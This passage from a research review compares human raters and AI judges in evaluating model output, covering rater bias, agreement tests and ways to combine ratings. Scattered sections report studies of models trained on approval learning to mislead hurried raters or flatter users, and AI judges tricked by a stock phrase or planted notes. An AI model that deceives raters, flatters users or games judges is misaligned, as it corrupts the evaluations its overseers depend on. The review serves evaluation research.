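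A new criterion should pass a test on outputs other than those that prompted it. In research for *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' programs, university instructors hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they could not tell whether it would work beyond the example that had prompted it. The tool now shows which parts of each new case match the criterion's conditions.

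Criteria also shift when AI judges compare answers. Feng and colleagues found that judges seemed to apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge wrote its own rubric first, its verdicts changed 16% less often when the two answers swapped places, and its rankings contained 11% fewer contradictions. Fixing the criteria in advance makes a judge more consistent, but it also stops the judge from revising them in response to the answers it sees. One of the professionals using EvalGen also had to choose between consistency and revising their criteria, and twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

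#### Failures found in use

Developers also find new failures by using their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

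This case is good evidence that evaluators should look beyond their rubrics, but weaker evidence that people notice new failures better than AI judges. Staff who rely on a model's work have reason to investigate a disappointing result, while an AI judge may have instructions to look for something else. A fairer comparison would give an AI judge the same records and ask it to report anything that seemed wrong.

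Once people have identified a failure, an AI judge can often look for it in other outputs. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends dividing the work this way, with people writing and auditing the criteria. People who only correct the judge's verdicts may start approving them without much thought. Models can also help write the criteria. Eight of the nine professionals who used EvalGen said its suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, although they later found others by reading outputs.

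### Whether people do better on new cases

People can be worse than AI judges when the task is new to both. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowdworkers to find errors in short promotional phrases about hotels. They included obvious errors as attention checks, such as a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the checks, while two AI judges, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, caught the Hudson River error. Specialists at a travel company reviewed a sample of the passages that crowdworkers had marked and found no error in slightly over half of them.

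The AI judges did poorly on less obvious errors. GPT-4o marked far too many passages, while o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. All these AI judges are old models, and the crowdworkers' marks were too unreliable to be a good standard. The study is therefore a reason to choose raters carefully, but it doesn't show whether specialists would have done better than the AI judges.

In other cases, people and AI judges notice the same fault but disagree about its importance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that did not cite the legal provision that decided the case. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, and all three noted the missing citation. The examiner who gave 1 point thought the answer had also failed to explain the good-faith exception, but one AI judge thought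 the reasoning was there.

The AI scores average 5.7, close to the human average of 5.3. But the AI judges' agreement would have hidden a serious dispute among the human examiners about what the answer deserved. One answer cannot show how common this is, and the human scores alone do not show which examiner was right. The human examiners were still useful because their disagreement showed that the marking standard needed attention.

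Even groups of experts can miss a new kind of failure. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, the company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found invented citations in 53 of them. All 53 had passed human peer review; the reviewers may not have thought to look up the references. Another conference, ICLR, then screened its 2026 submissions with an automated citation checker, but reported a significant rate of false alarms.

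None of these studies directly tests whether people or AI judges are better at noticing a failure that nobody has listed. Researchers could test this by planting several unusual faults in real outputs and asking both groups what, if anything, is wrong, with the same sources and time limits. They would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, and include outputs that are sound but look unfamiliar. The faults should come from several groups of people and from models, because faults from a single source could favour evaluators similar to that source.

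## What human evaluators miss

People can miss as many faults as AI judges do, and sometimes the same ones. What they catch depends on who they are, how much time they have, whether the output misleads them and whether they do the rating themselves.

### Which people the evaluation asks

In Narayanan's comparison, 16 systems summarized 100 news articles, and an AI judge agreed far more with three experts than with five crowdworkers about the same summaries. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did (correlations of 0.01 to 0.07), so a weak judge does not explain the gap. Replacing the smallest judge with one 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

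The crowdworkers still agreed with each other. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

Raters can agree with one another without measuring what the researcher wants, because agreement only requires that they respond to the same thing. If five people rate summaries by how interesting they find the news story, they may agree closely, but they will give all 16 summaries of a story similar scores, so their ratings won't show which system writes best. The crowdworkers' ratings followed a similar pattern. The system that wrote a summary explained about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than expected by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

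The usual reliability checks on a panel cannot detect this problem because they only measure consistency. Narayanan suggests also checking how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the systems being compared.

The experts and crowdworkers had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Either the people or the procedure could explain the difference, so the result does not show that crowdworkers are poor raters. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, this was the only one that allowed the comparison for individual outputs, so nobody knows how common such gaps are.

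### A liking for length, confidence and agreement

Raters who don't check an answer may judge it by its length, tone or layout. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that models trained on their ratings therefore learn to sound sure. Raters can also favour certain authors, as the Rwandan clinicians did with answers written by people.

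In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants' choices are valid evidence of which system people enjoy, but a poor guide to which one is right.

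AI judges share these preferences and can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People and models then chose between the plain and exaggerated versions. People picked the flattering version about half the time, while three AI judges picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, exaggeration made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (an average correlation of −0.12) but made a model trained to predict human preferences more likely to choose it (+0.36).

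That model had probably picked up the habit from its training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The better answers may have used more lists, so this was not necessarily a bias. But a model that learns to reward lists will also reward them where they add nothing.

Models trained on human raters' scores may learn to please the raters without improving. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unsupported claims.

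Developers can reduce the bias in models. After Bharadwaj and colleagues gave models extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, the models disagreed with the human majority in 33% of comparisons, down from 39%. The model judges in this study are old, so newer ones may be less biased.

### Outputs that are too long or too specialised to check

Careful rating takes time even when the answers are short. The 20 graduate-level raters in the study by Feng and colleagues needed an average of 7.3 minutes to choose between two answers from models of different ability, and 10.4 minutes for harder pairs, in which one model had written both answers. When the order of the answers was reversed, the raters' verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a different person judged each pair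 the second time, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while the Gemini figures reflect only one model's inconsistency.

Long research reports are much harder to check. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written reports on questions they had proposed themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew they had to pass these to receive full pay. They still judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Since 120 of these contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists' main mistake was therefore probably approving false claims.

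The specialists then did much better with help from AI agents. In each of three further rounds, an agent searched the literature and gave its own verdict and evidence on each claim. When its verdict disagreed with the current label, the specialist decided which had the stronger case. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, compared with about 73% for the agent alone. It reached 90.9% after the third, with stronger agents. The specialists also spent more time on the claims in each round, so the agents may not account for all of the improvement.

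In the first round, the agent was wrong on 23 claims that the specialists had originally judged correctly, and the specialists switched to the wrong verdict on only four of them. On another 16 claims, the specialist and the agent were both wrong at the start, and the specialists corrected none of these. A specialist who reviews an agent's verdicts can catch errors that only one of them made, but is likely to miss errors they both made.

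Models can become more accurate without becoming easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models and found that larger models and further training produced more accurate answers, but the justifications did not help raters recognise wrong answers any better, and sometimes helped less. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding relevant outside information did. Developers may also be able to make errors easier to notice. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions about images, with heavier penalties for mistakes on questions where people tend to miss them. The models became more accurate, and people recognised the remaining errors more easily.

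### Wrong answers that persuade

An answer can also mislead someone who is trying to check it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to earn high scores from a second model that predicted human approval. Raters then had three minutes to decide whether each of its answers to questions about long stories was correct. They accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers the model gave before this training, depending on the version of the experiment, and 65% to 70% of those it gave afterwards. For computer programs, which raters had ten minutes to check, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The training hardly improved the model's accuracy.

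A later examination of the code casts doubt on the effect of the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers was never given the stories. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults and used a newer model, the training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

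They fixed only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the tests with people. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on ratings teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence that hurried raters are easy to mislead, since they accepted over 40% of the wrong answers about stories even before the disputed training.

More recent experiments suggest that people do not learn to distrust a bad source unless they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one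 21% of the time. Those who did not followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. In this second group, the always-right assistant was more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their own answers.

Raters rarely receive such feedback either. But they might resist better than these participants, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard, and raters usually read an output without arguing with the model that wrote it.

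AI judges share this weakness. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes a language model that answered 0.9% of questions wrongly without any notes from others. When a hesitant note from another participant suggested a wrong answer, the error rate rose to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session's organiser raised it to 49.9%. Adding a false explanation and placing the note before the question raised it to 90.0%.

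Some AI judges also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can make a judge accept a wrong answer. A person who checks a sample of accepted answers should easily notice this.

### Raters who use AI

Some people secretly ask a language model to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers often miss them. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models when a task requires writing. Nine of the surveyed researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts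 of the survey.

These figures do not measure how often people use AI to choose a rating. Clicking on a number takes little effort, so people have less to gain from cheating, but they may be tempted when a difficult comparison takes ten minutes. AI use would also be harder to detect in ratings, because the researchers most often recognised it by the style of the text or by unusually fast work, and a numerical rating has no text to examine.

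AI is little help in catching cheating, because programs that detect AI-written text become much less reliable when someone paraphrases it. Warnings and technical obstacles, such as blocking copy and paste, can make cheating less convenient but do not prevent it.

### Rating with AI assistance

Evaluators can also give raters AI help openly, but showing them a model's suggestions can influence their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. The model scored significantly higher against their labels than against labels from unassisted people. So if evaluators show raters an AI judge's verdicts and then check the judge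 against the resulting ratings, they are partly comparing the judge with itself.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to avoid this over-reliance. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which careful human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6%.

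The researchers measured the AI rater's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human raters. Giving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI rater raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Shi and colleagues had found no rule that reliably improved on the better of the human and AI verdicts, so this method probably depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy.

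Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages did not have this problem. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. It was 64.0% when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. With this evidence, the combined method reached 91.3% accuracy.

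*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people who checked AI answers against a document missed more wrong answers when they saw AI-written explanations. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise between speed and accuracy on simple questions. For harder questions, giving people the whole document may work better.

However, the benefit of assistance did not last in the DeepMind experiments. By a later round, the raters had become better at the task, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now reduced accuracy. An evaluator who gives raters assistance would therefore need to keep checking that it helps. Combining people with the AI rater still worked, with an accuracy of 90.3%.

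### Which evaluators are independent of the judge

The argument from shared training assumes that people are less likely than another AI judge to make the same errors as models. This is most likely to be true of people who work from the sources and reach a verdict before they see an AI's opinion. The specialists in *DeepFact* had done this, which may be why they usually did not defer to the agent when it was wrong. People seem to keep much of this independence when an AI gives them only evidence, although it still influences their rating by choosing which evidence to show.

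Raters who judge by length, confidence or flattery are less independent of AI judges, even if they never use AI, because AI judges can learn the same preferences from human ratings. Both may then accept a polished wrong answer. Raters who see the AI judge's verdict are even less independent, and those who copy it are not independent at all.

Copying can have a large effect. In the earlier example, an independent person would find 12 of the 20 faults that AI judge A misses, and a second AI judge, B, would find about 10. If one rater in three secretly asks A for the answer, those raters will find none of the 20, and the average per rater falls to 8, fewer than B finds. If they instead ask a different model as good as B, the average falls only to about 11, but the evaluator is then paying people for verdicts that B could provide for much less.

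Independence is also of little use if an evaluator measures the wrong thing. Narayanan's crowdworkers gave ratings that were almost unrelated to the AI judge's, so by that measure they were nearly ideal independent evaluators. But their ratings barely distinguished one system from another, so they could not have corrected the judge's mistakes about which system wrote better summaries.

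## How to test whether people are needed, and how many ratings to collect

An evaluator can use a small sample of ratings from suitable raters to test whether an AI judge could rate the rest of the outputs. The result applies only to that judge, prompt and kind of output, so each evaluation needs its own test. Even if the judge passes, people still have to correct its average scores and look for errors it makes with confidence.

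### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test with a yes-or-no result. It measures whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of the group's own members does. The evaluator needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs, which the raters and the judge all rate. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each output, measure how closely the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how closely the left-out rater agrees with them.
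2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share. If it is, the judge beats this rater.
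5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate 100 answers about assisted dying as balanced or unbalanced, and the evaluator leaves out Ana to compare her with the judge. The judge is closer to Ben and Chloe on 12 answers, Ana is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.82 and Ana's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 0.68 (0.88 minus 0.2), and it does so by a statistically significant margin. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to exceed 0.78, and its lead of 0.04 could easily be chance.

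The judge therefore beats Ana under one allowance but not the other, although Ana represented Ben and Chloe slightly better than the judge did. Passing means that a judge is not much worse than a rater, and the allowance sets how much worse it can be. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset at values above 0.3, and almost every judge failed at values below 0.05. An evaluator should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

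The researchers tried six models, all now old, as judges on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some prompt. The result often depended on the criterion, so it is safer to test each one separately. For photographs of skin lesions, every judge passed on criteria about colour, but the judges struggled with those about shape.

The test works only if the same people rate all the outputs, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each output, it draws a few human ratings at random, replaces one with the judge's rating and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the outputs. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. If the people alone reach an alpha of 0.60, the panels that include the judge must stay above 0.56.

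Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. They passed in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompts, although trying five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 outputs were often enough. The researchers recommend the test only where the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters agree too little for a judge to preserve their agreement.

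#### What passing does not show

The test cannot detect errors that the whole panel misses. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when ratings are categorical, a judge gets a perfect score by always giving the majority's rating. If all three raters overlook the wrong arrival time in the message to the grandmother, a judge that flags the error scores lower on that message than one that misses it.

A judge can also pass the test without finding many faults. In one dataset, raters gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B gave similarly high scores and passed on this criterion, while the other judges gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Across all four criteria, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters' scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight, but this cannot help much if the sample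 contains hardly any serious faults.

A pass also doesn't carry over to other people or other material. Omar and colleagues point out that a judge can pass with a mixed panel while disagreeing with a smaller group inside it, and suggest running the test separately for each group. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each subject area. They also warn that a researcher could recruit weak raters to make a judge look good, so a report should state who the raters were and how well they agreed. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) add in *LLJ Cards* that agreement with a chosen standard is only one part of validity. An evaluator should also consider what would happen if people acted on wrong scores.

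### Comparisons that flatter the judge

The alternative annotator test compares the judge and each left-out rater with the same remaining raters. Many published comparisons don't, and He and colleagues measured how much this matters by re-examining the best judges from three earlier studies of software tasks. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of program code. In another, six people rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes explaining their changes. In the third, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were.

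The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of the comparisons. The usual method compares the first two columns of figures, while the held-out-human comparison uses the first and third.

| Ratings | Judge and combined human ratings | People and each other | Held-out person and the others' combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all items | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Reason given for a change, all items | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
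| Reason given for a change, disputed items | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Adequacy of Java code summaries, disputed items | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The judge wins all four comparisons under the usual method. The held-out-human method puts the judge behind on the first two, although the readability difference could be due to chance. It also removes most of the judge's lead on the disputed commit messages, and the remaining lead is not significant.

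The judge still leads on the disputed code summaries, but for a different reason. He et al. called a summary disputed if its three raters all gave different scores. Some of these summaries were hard to rate, but on others a rater had probably made a mistake. Selecting summaries this way guarantees that the raters agree poorly. It doesn't put the judge at the same disadvantage, because the judge's ratings played no part in the selection.

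To measure the effect, the researchers put a person in the judge's place. They left out one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared all three. The left-out rater had a lead of 0.48 over the other two, larger than GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.26 on the same summaries. The judge's apparent superiority therefore came from how the researchers selected the summaries. An evaluator who wants to study disputed cases should use one group of raters to find them and another to measure agreement.

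When a comparison needs a single figure, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which needs neither combined ratings nor a definition of disputed items:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

For each item i, Jᵢ is the average distance between the judge's score and the raters' scores, Hᵢ is the average distance between two raters, and Rᵢ is the expected distance between a rater and a random score. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Hᵢ, or zero if that is negative, so items people agree on count most. A judge that scores at random gets 0, and one that is as close to the raters as they are to each other gets 1. On the reasons given in commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76.

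Newer judges were not consistently better elsewhere either. On every task and criterion, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all agreed with the combined ratings significantly less than a held-out person did. They used prompts written for older models, so better prompts might help. The human ratings were also sometimes a weak standard. The students agreed so little about readability that even a judge better at recognizing readable code might have scored badly.

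### Combining many AI ratings with a few human ones

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if the evaluator only wants to know how good a model's output is on average. The judge rates every output, people rate a random sample, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average:

estimate = mean AI rating of all outputs + mean (human rating − AI rating) of the outputs that both rated

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 messages. People rate a random sample of 200 and pass 72%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 200. The judge is 7 points too lenient on the sample, so the estimate for all the messages is 73%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods reviewed in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). This method corrects the judge's average error even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge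 makes the estimate less precise.

The remedy is to multiply every AI rating in the formula by a weight, λ, which is smaller for a worse judge. If AI ratings are unlimited, the first term has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is that of (human rating − λ × AI rating) divided by the number of human ratings, n. The best weight is λ = rσₕ/σₐ, where r is the correlation between human and AI ratings, and σₕ and σₐ are their standard deviations. The variance is then

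σₕ²(1 − r²)/n

Human ratings alone would give a variance of σₕ²/n. In the best case, the judge therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction r², the squared correlation. The table shows this reduction for a fairly good judge and for the two correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues found between AI judges and individual people in Indian languages: 0.418 for task quality and 0.207 for linguistic acceptability.

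| Correlation with human ratings | Best-case saving | Human ratings needed instead of 1,000 | Human ratings needed without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 | 600 |
| 0.418 | 17% | 825 | 1,164 |
| 0.207 | 4% | 957 | 1,586 |

The last column assumes that human and AI ratings vary equally. If the AI ratings are not weighted, a judge whose correlation with human ratings is below 0.5 makes the estimate less precise than using human ratings alone. Even with the best weight, a judge with a correlation of 0.207 saves almost nothing, however cheap it is.

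Shen and colleagues improve on this by modelling the judge's errors. If the judge flags a share t of the bad outputs and a share f of the good ones, and a share θ of all outputs are bad, then it flags a share f + (t − f)θ of all outputs. For example, if t = 0.80, f = 0.05 and the judge flags 12% of outputs, then θ is 0.07/0.75, or about 9%. With few human ratings, t and f are very uncertain, so the method restricts them to ranges that the human ratings make plausible. Its estimates had up to about 9% less mean squared error than those of comparable methods. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% less error than the best alternative. These gains were largest when human ratings were scarce.

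#### The limit for the strongest models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model can save at most half of the human ratings. For example, suppose the evaluated model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge gets 10 of its 100 verdicts wrong. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 good ones. Its verdicts then correlate at 0.67 with the truth, so the saving is 44%. If it instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five good ones, the saving is only 20%. As the evaluated model's errors become rarer, the best case approaches 50%. The paper also reports that savings in practice are smaller than the theoretical limit.

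The condition often holds for the newest models. When a developer evaluates the strongest model available, the only possible model judges are that model, a similar one or a weaker one. Human ratings are also most expensive for these models, because few people can check their answers. To avoid the limit, the evaluator has to make the judge more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at answering, for example by giving the judge verified reference answers.

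#### Choosing which outputs people rate

An evaluator can also use fewer human ratings to measure how well the judge agrees with people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples of outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each. People then rate only the sample where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the outputs. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human ratings than a single random sample to reach the same precision. On one medical dataset, it saved up to $1,042.

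The method assumes that a sample typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how they agree with people. This assumption is least certain when models share a blind spot, because if they all miss a fault, their ratings don't show which outputs contain it.

### Sending individual cases to people

A developer can use a corrected average to estimate how often a model fails, but not to identify which answers are wrong. To correct individual verdicts, evaluators often send people the cases where a judge is least confident or several judges disagree. This raised accuracy in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

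However, escalation finds only errors on which a judge is uncertain or several judges disagree. It would miss shared errors, such as the 29 on which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed.

The evaluator therefore also needs people to audit a random sample of the outputs that the judge confidently approved. If 2% of these outputs contain a fault, an audit of 150 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming people recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 60% of faults, the audit needs about 250 outputs for the same chance. When an audit of n outputs finds no faults, the share with a fault that people can recognise is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the share could still be as high as 2% after an audit of 150 finds none.

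#### When more agreement adds nothing

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding what to do next with a doubtful label. In its example, the first rater compares two answers and wrongly prefers the longer one. If two reviewers then approve that choice, their approval doesn't establish that it is correct, because they may also favour long answers.

Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct, and reviewers approve correct labels 90% of the time. Half of wrong labels result from a bias that the reviewers share, so reviewers approve these 90% of the time too. They approve the other wrong labels only 10% of the time. If you treated every approval as independent evidence, you would calculate an 88% chance that the label is correct after two approvals and a 99.9% chance after ten. The true probability is about 82% in both cases, because reviewers approve labels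 that result from the shared bias as often as they approve correct ones.

JABER jointly estimates the chance that the label is correct and the chance that a shared bias is at work. It then chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a new label from scratch, send the case for a final decision or leave it unresolved. It plans several steps ahead and weighs the cost of each action against the risk of accepting a wrong label.

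JABER's gains were modest. In simulations where a shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately, and by 10.05% compared with one that looked only one step ahead. In a test on factual claims with real AI models, JABER made no labelling errors, and its combined penalty was 2.67% and 16.99% lower than with these two alternatives, respectively. Its choices are optimal only if the evaluator already knows how accurate the reviewers are and how often they share a bias, and learning this usually takes human ratings.

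#### Too many false alarms

Escalation also fails if people receive so many false alarms that they have no time for the real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Analysts there review the failures that AI judges flag, such as false claims, excessive praise and poor handling of a student in crisis. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. Once, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

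The company made three changes to 21 of its judges. It chose the best model for each kind of failure and rewrote the rubrics so that only clear, important failures counted. For most kinds of failure, it also ran the judge three to five times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. On 2,482 invented test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88).

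The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People checked all 88 later flags, whereas fixed rules settled many of the earlier ones. The team had also used the same test cases to adjust the judges, so results on new cases may be worse.

The new judges caught all 570 invented cases of severe failure, but nobody measured how many moderate failures they miss. Requiring all five runs to fail an answer makes such misses more likely. If a single run catches a borderline failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all five catch it only 33% of the time. Runs of the same model usually agree, so the real drop is probably smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because other safeguards protect students directly, and they say the rule would not suit a system that blocks harmful messages as they appear. The missed failures are among the answers the judges passed, so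 checking the flags more carefully would not reveal them.

### Dividing a budget of 1,000 ratings

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 messages like the one to the grandmother are acceptable, and can afford 1,000 ratings by trained raters. Its AI judge has rated every message several times, so the company can see where the judge's verdicts vary. It could divide the human ratings like this:

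| Human ratings | Messages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 random messages, three raters each | Test whether the judge can replace a rater |
| 400 | 400 more random messages, one rater each | Estimate the share that is acceptable and audit the judge's approvals |
| 200 | 200 messages on which the judge's verdicts vary most | Correct individual verdicts |
| 100 | Kept in reserve | Check new kinds of message |

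The company sets the allowance for the alternative annotator test at 0.15 in advance. The company can use the judge's ratings in the estimate even if the judge fails the test.

The estimate uses all 500 random messages, with one human rating for each. If about 80% of messages are acceptable, human ratings alone would give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Adding a judge that correlates at 0.7 with the raters reduces this to 2.5 points, but one that correlates at 0.207 reduces it only to 3.4. The 200 uncertain messages don't belong in this calculation because the company chose them for being difficult.

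The random messages also let raters catch errors among the judge's confident approvals, which they would miss if they reviewed only the uncertain messages. Suppose the judge confidently approved 400 of the 500 random messages, and raters reject 8 of those. That 2% rate suggests about 160 errors among the 8,000 messages the judge confidently approved overall, though the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 310.

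The reserve is for changes in use, such as the first messages in Bengali. If a supplier updates the judge, the company can first test the new version without collecting new human ratings, by running it on the 500 messages that people have already rated.

The first results may also change the plan. If the judge's correlation with the raters is only about 0.2, its uncertainty is probably a poor guide to which messages are wrong. The company should then spend the 200 ratings on more randomly chosen messages, which would reduce the margin of error to about 2.9 points. If most of the eight confident errors involve journeys with a change of trains, the company should either give the judge the timetable or have people check all such messages, and then audit a new random sample.
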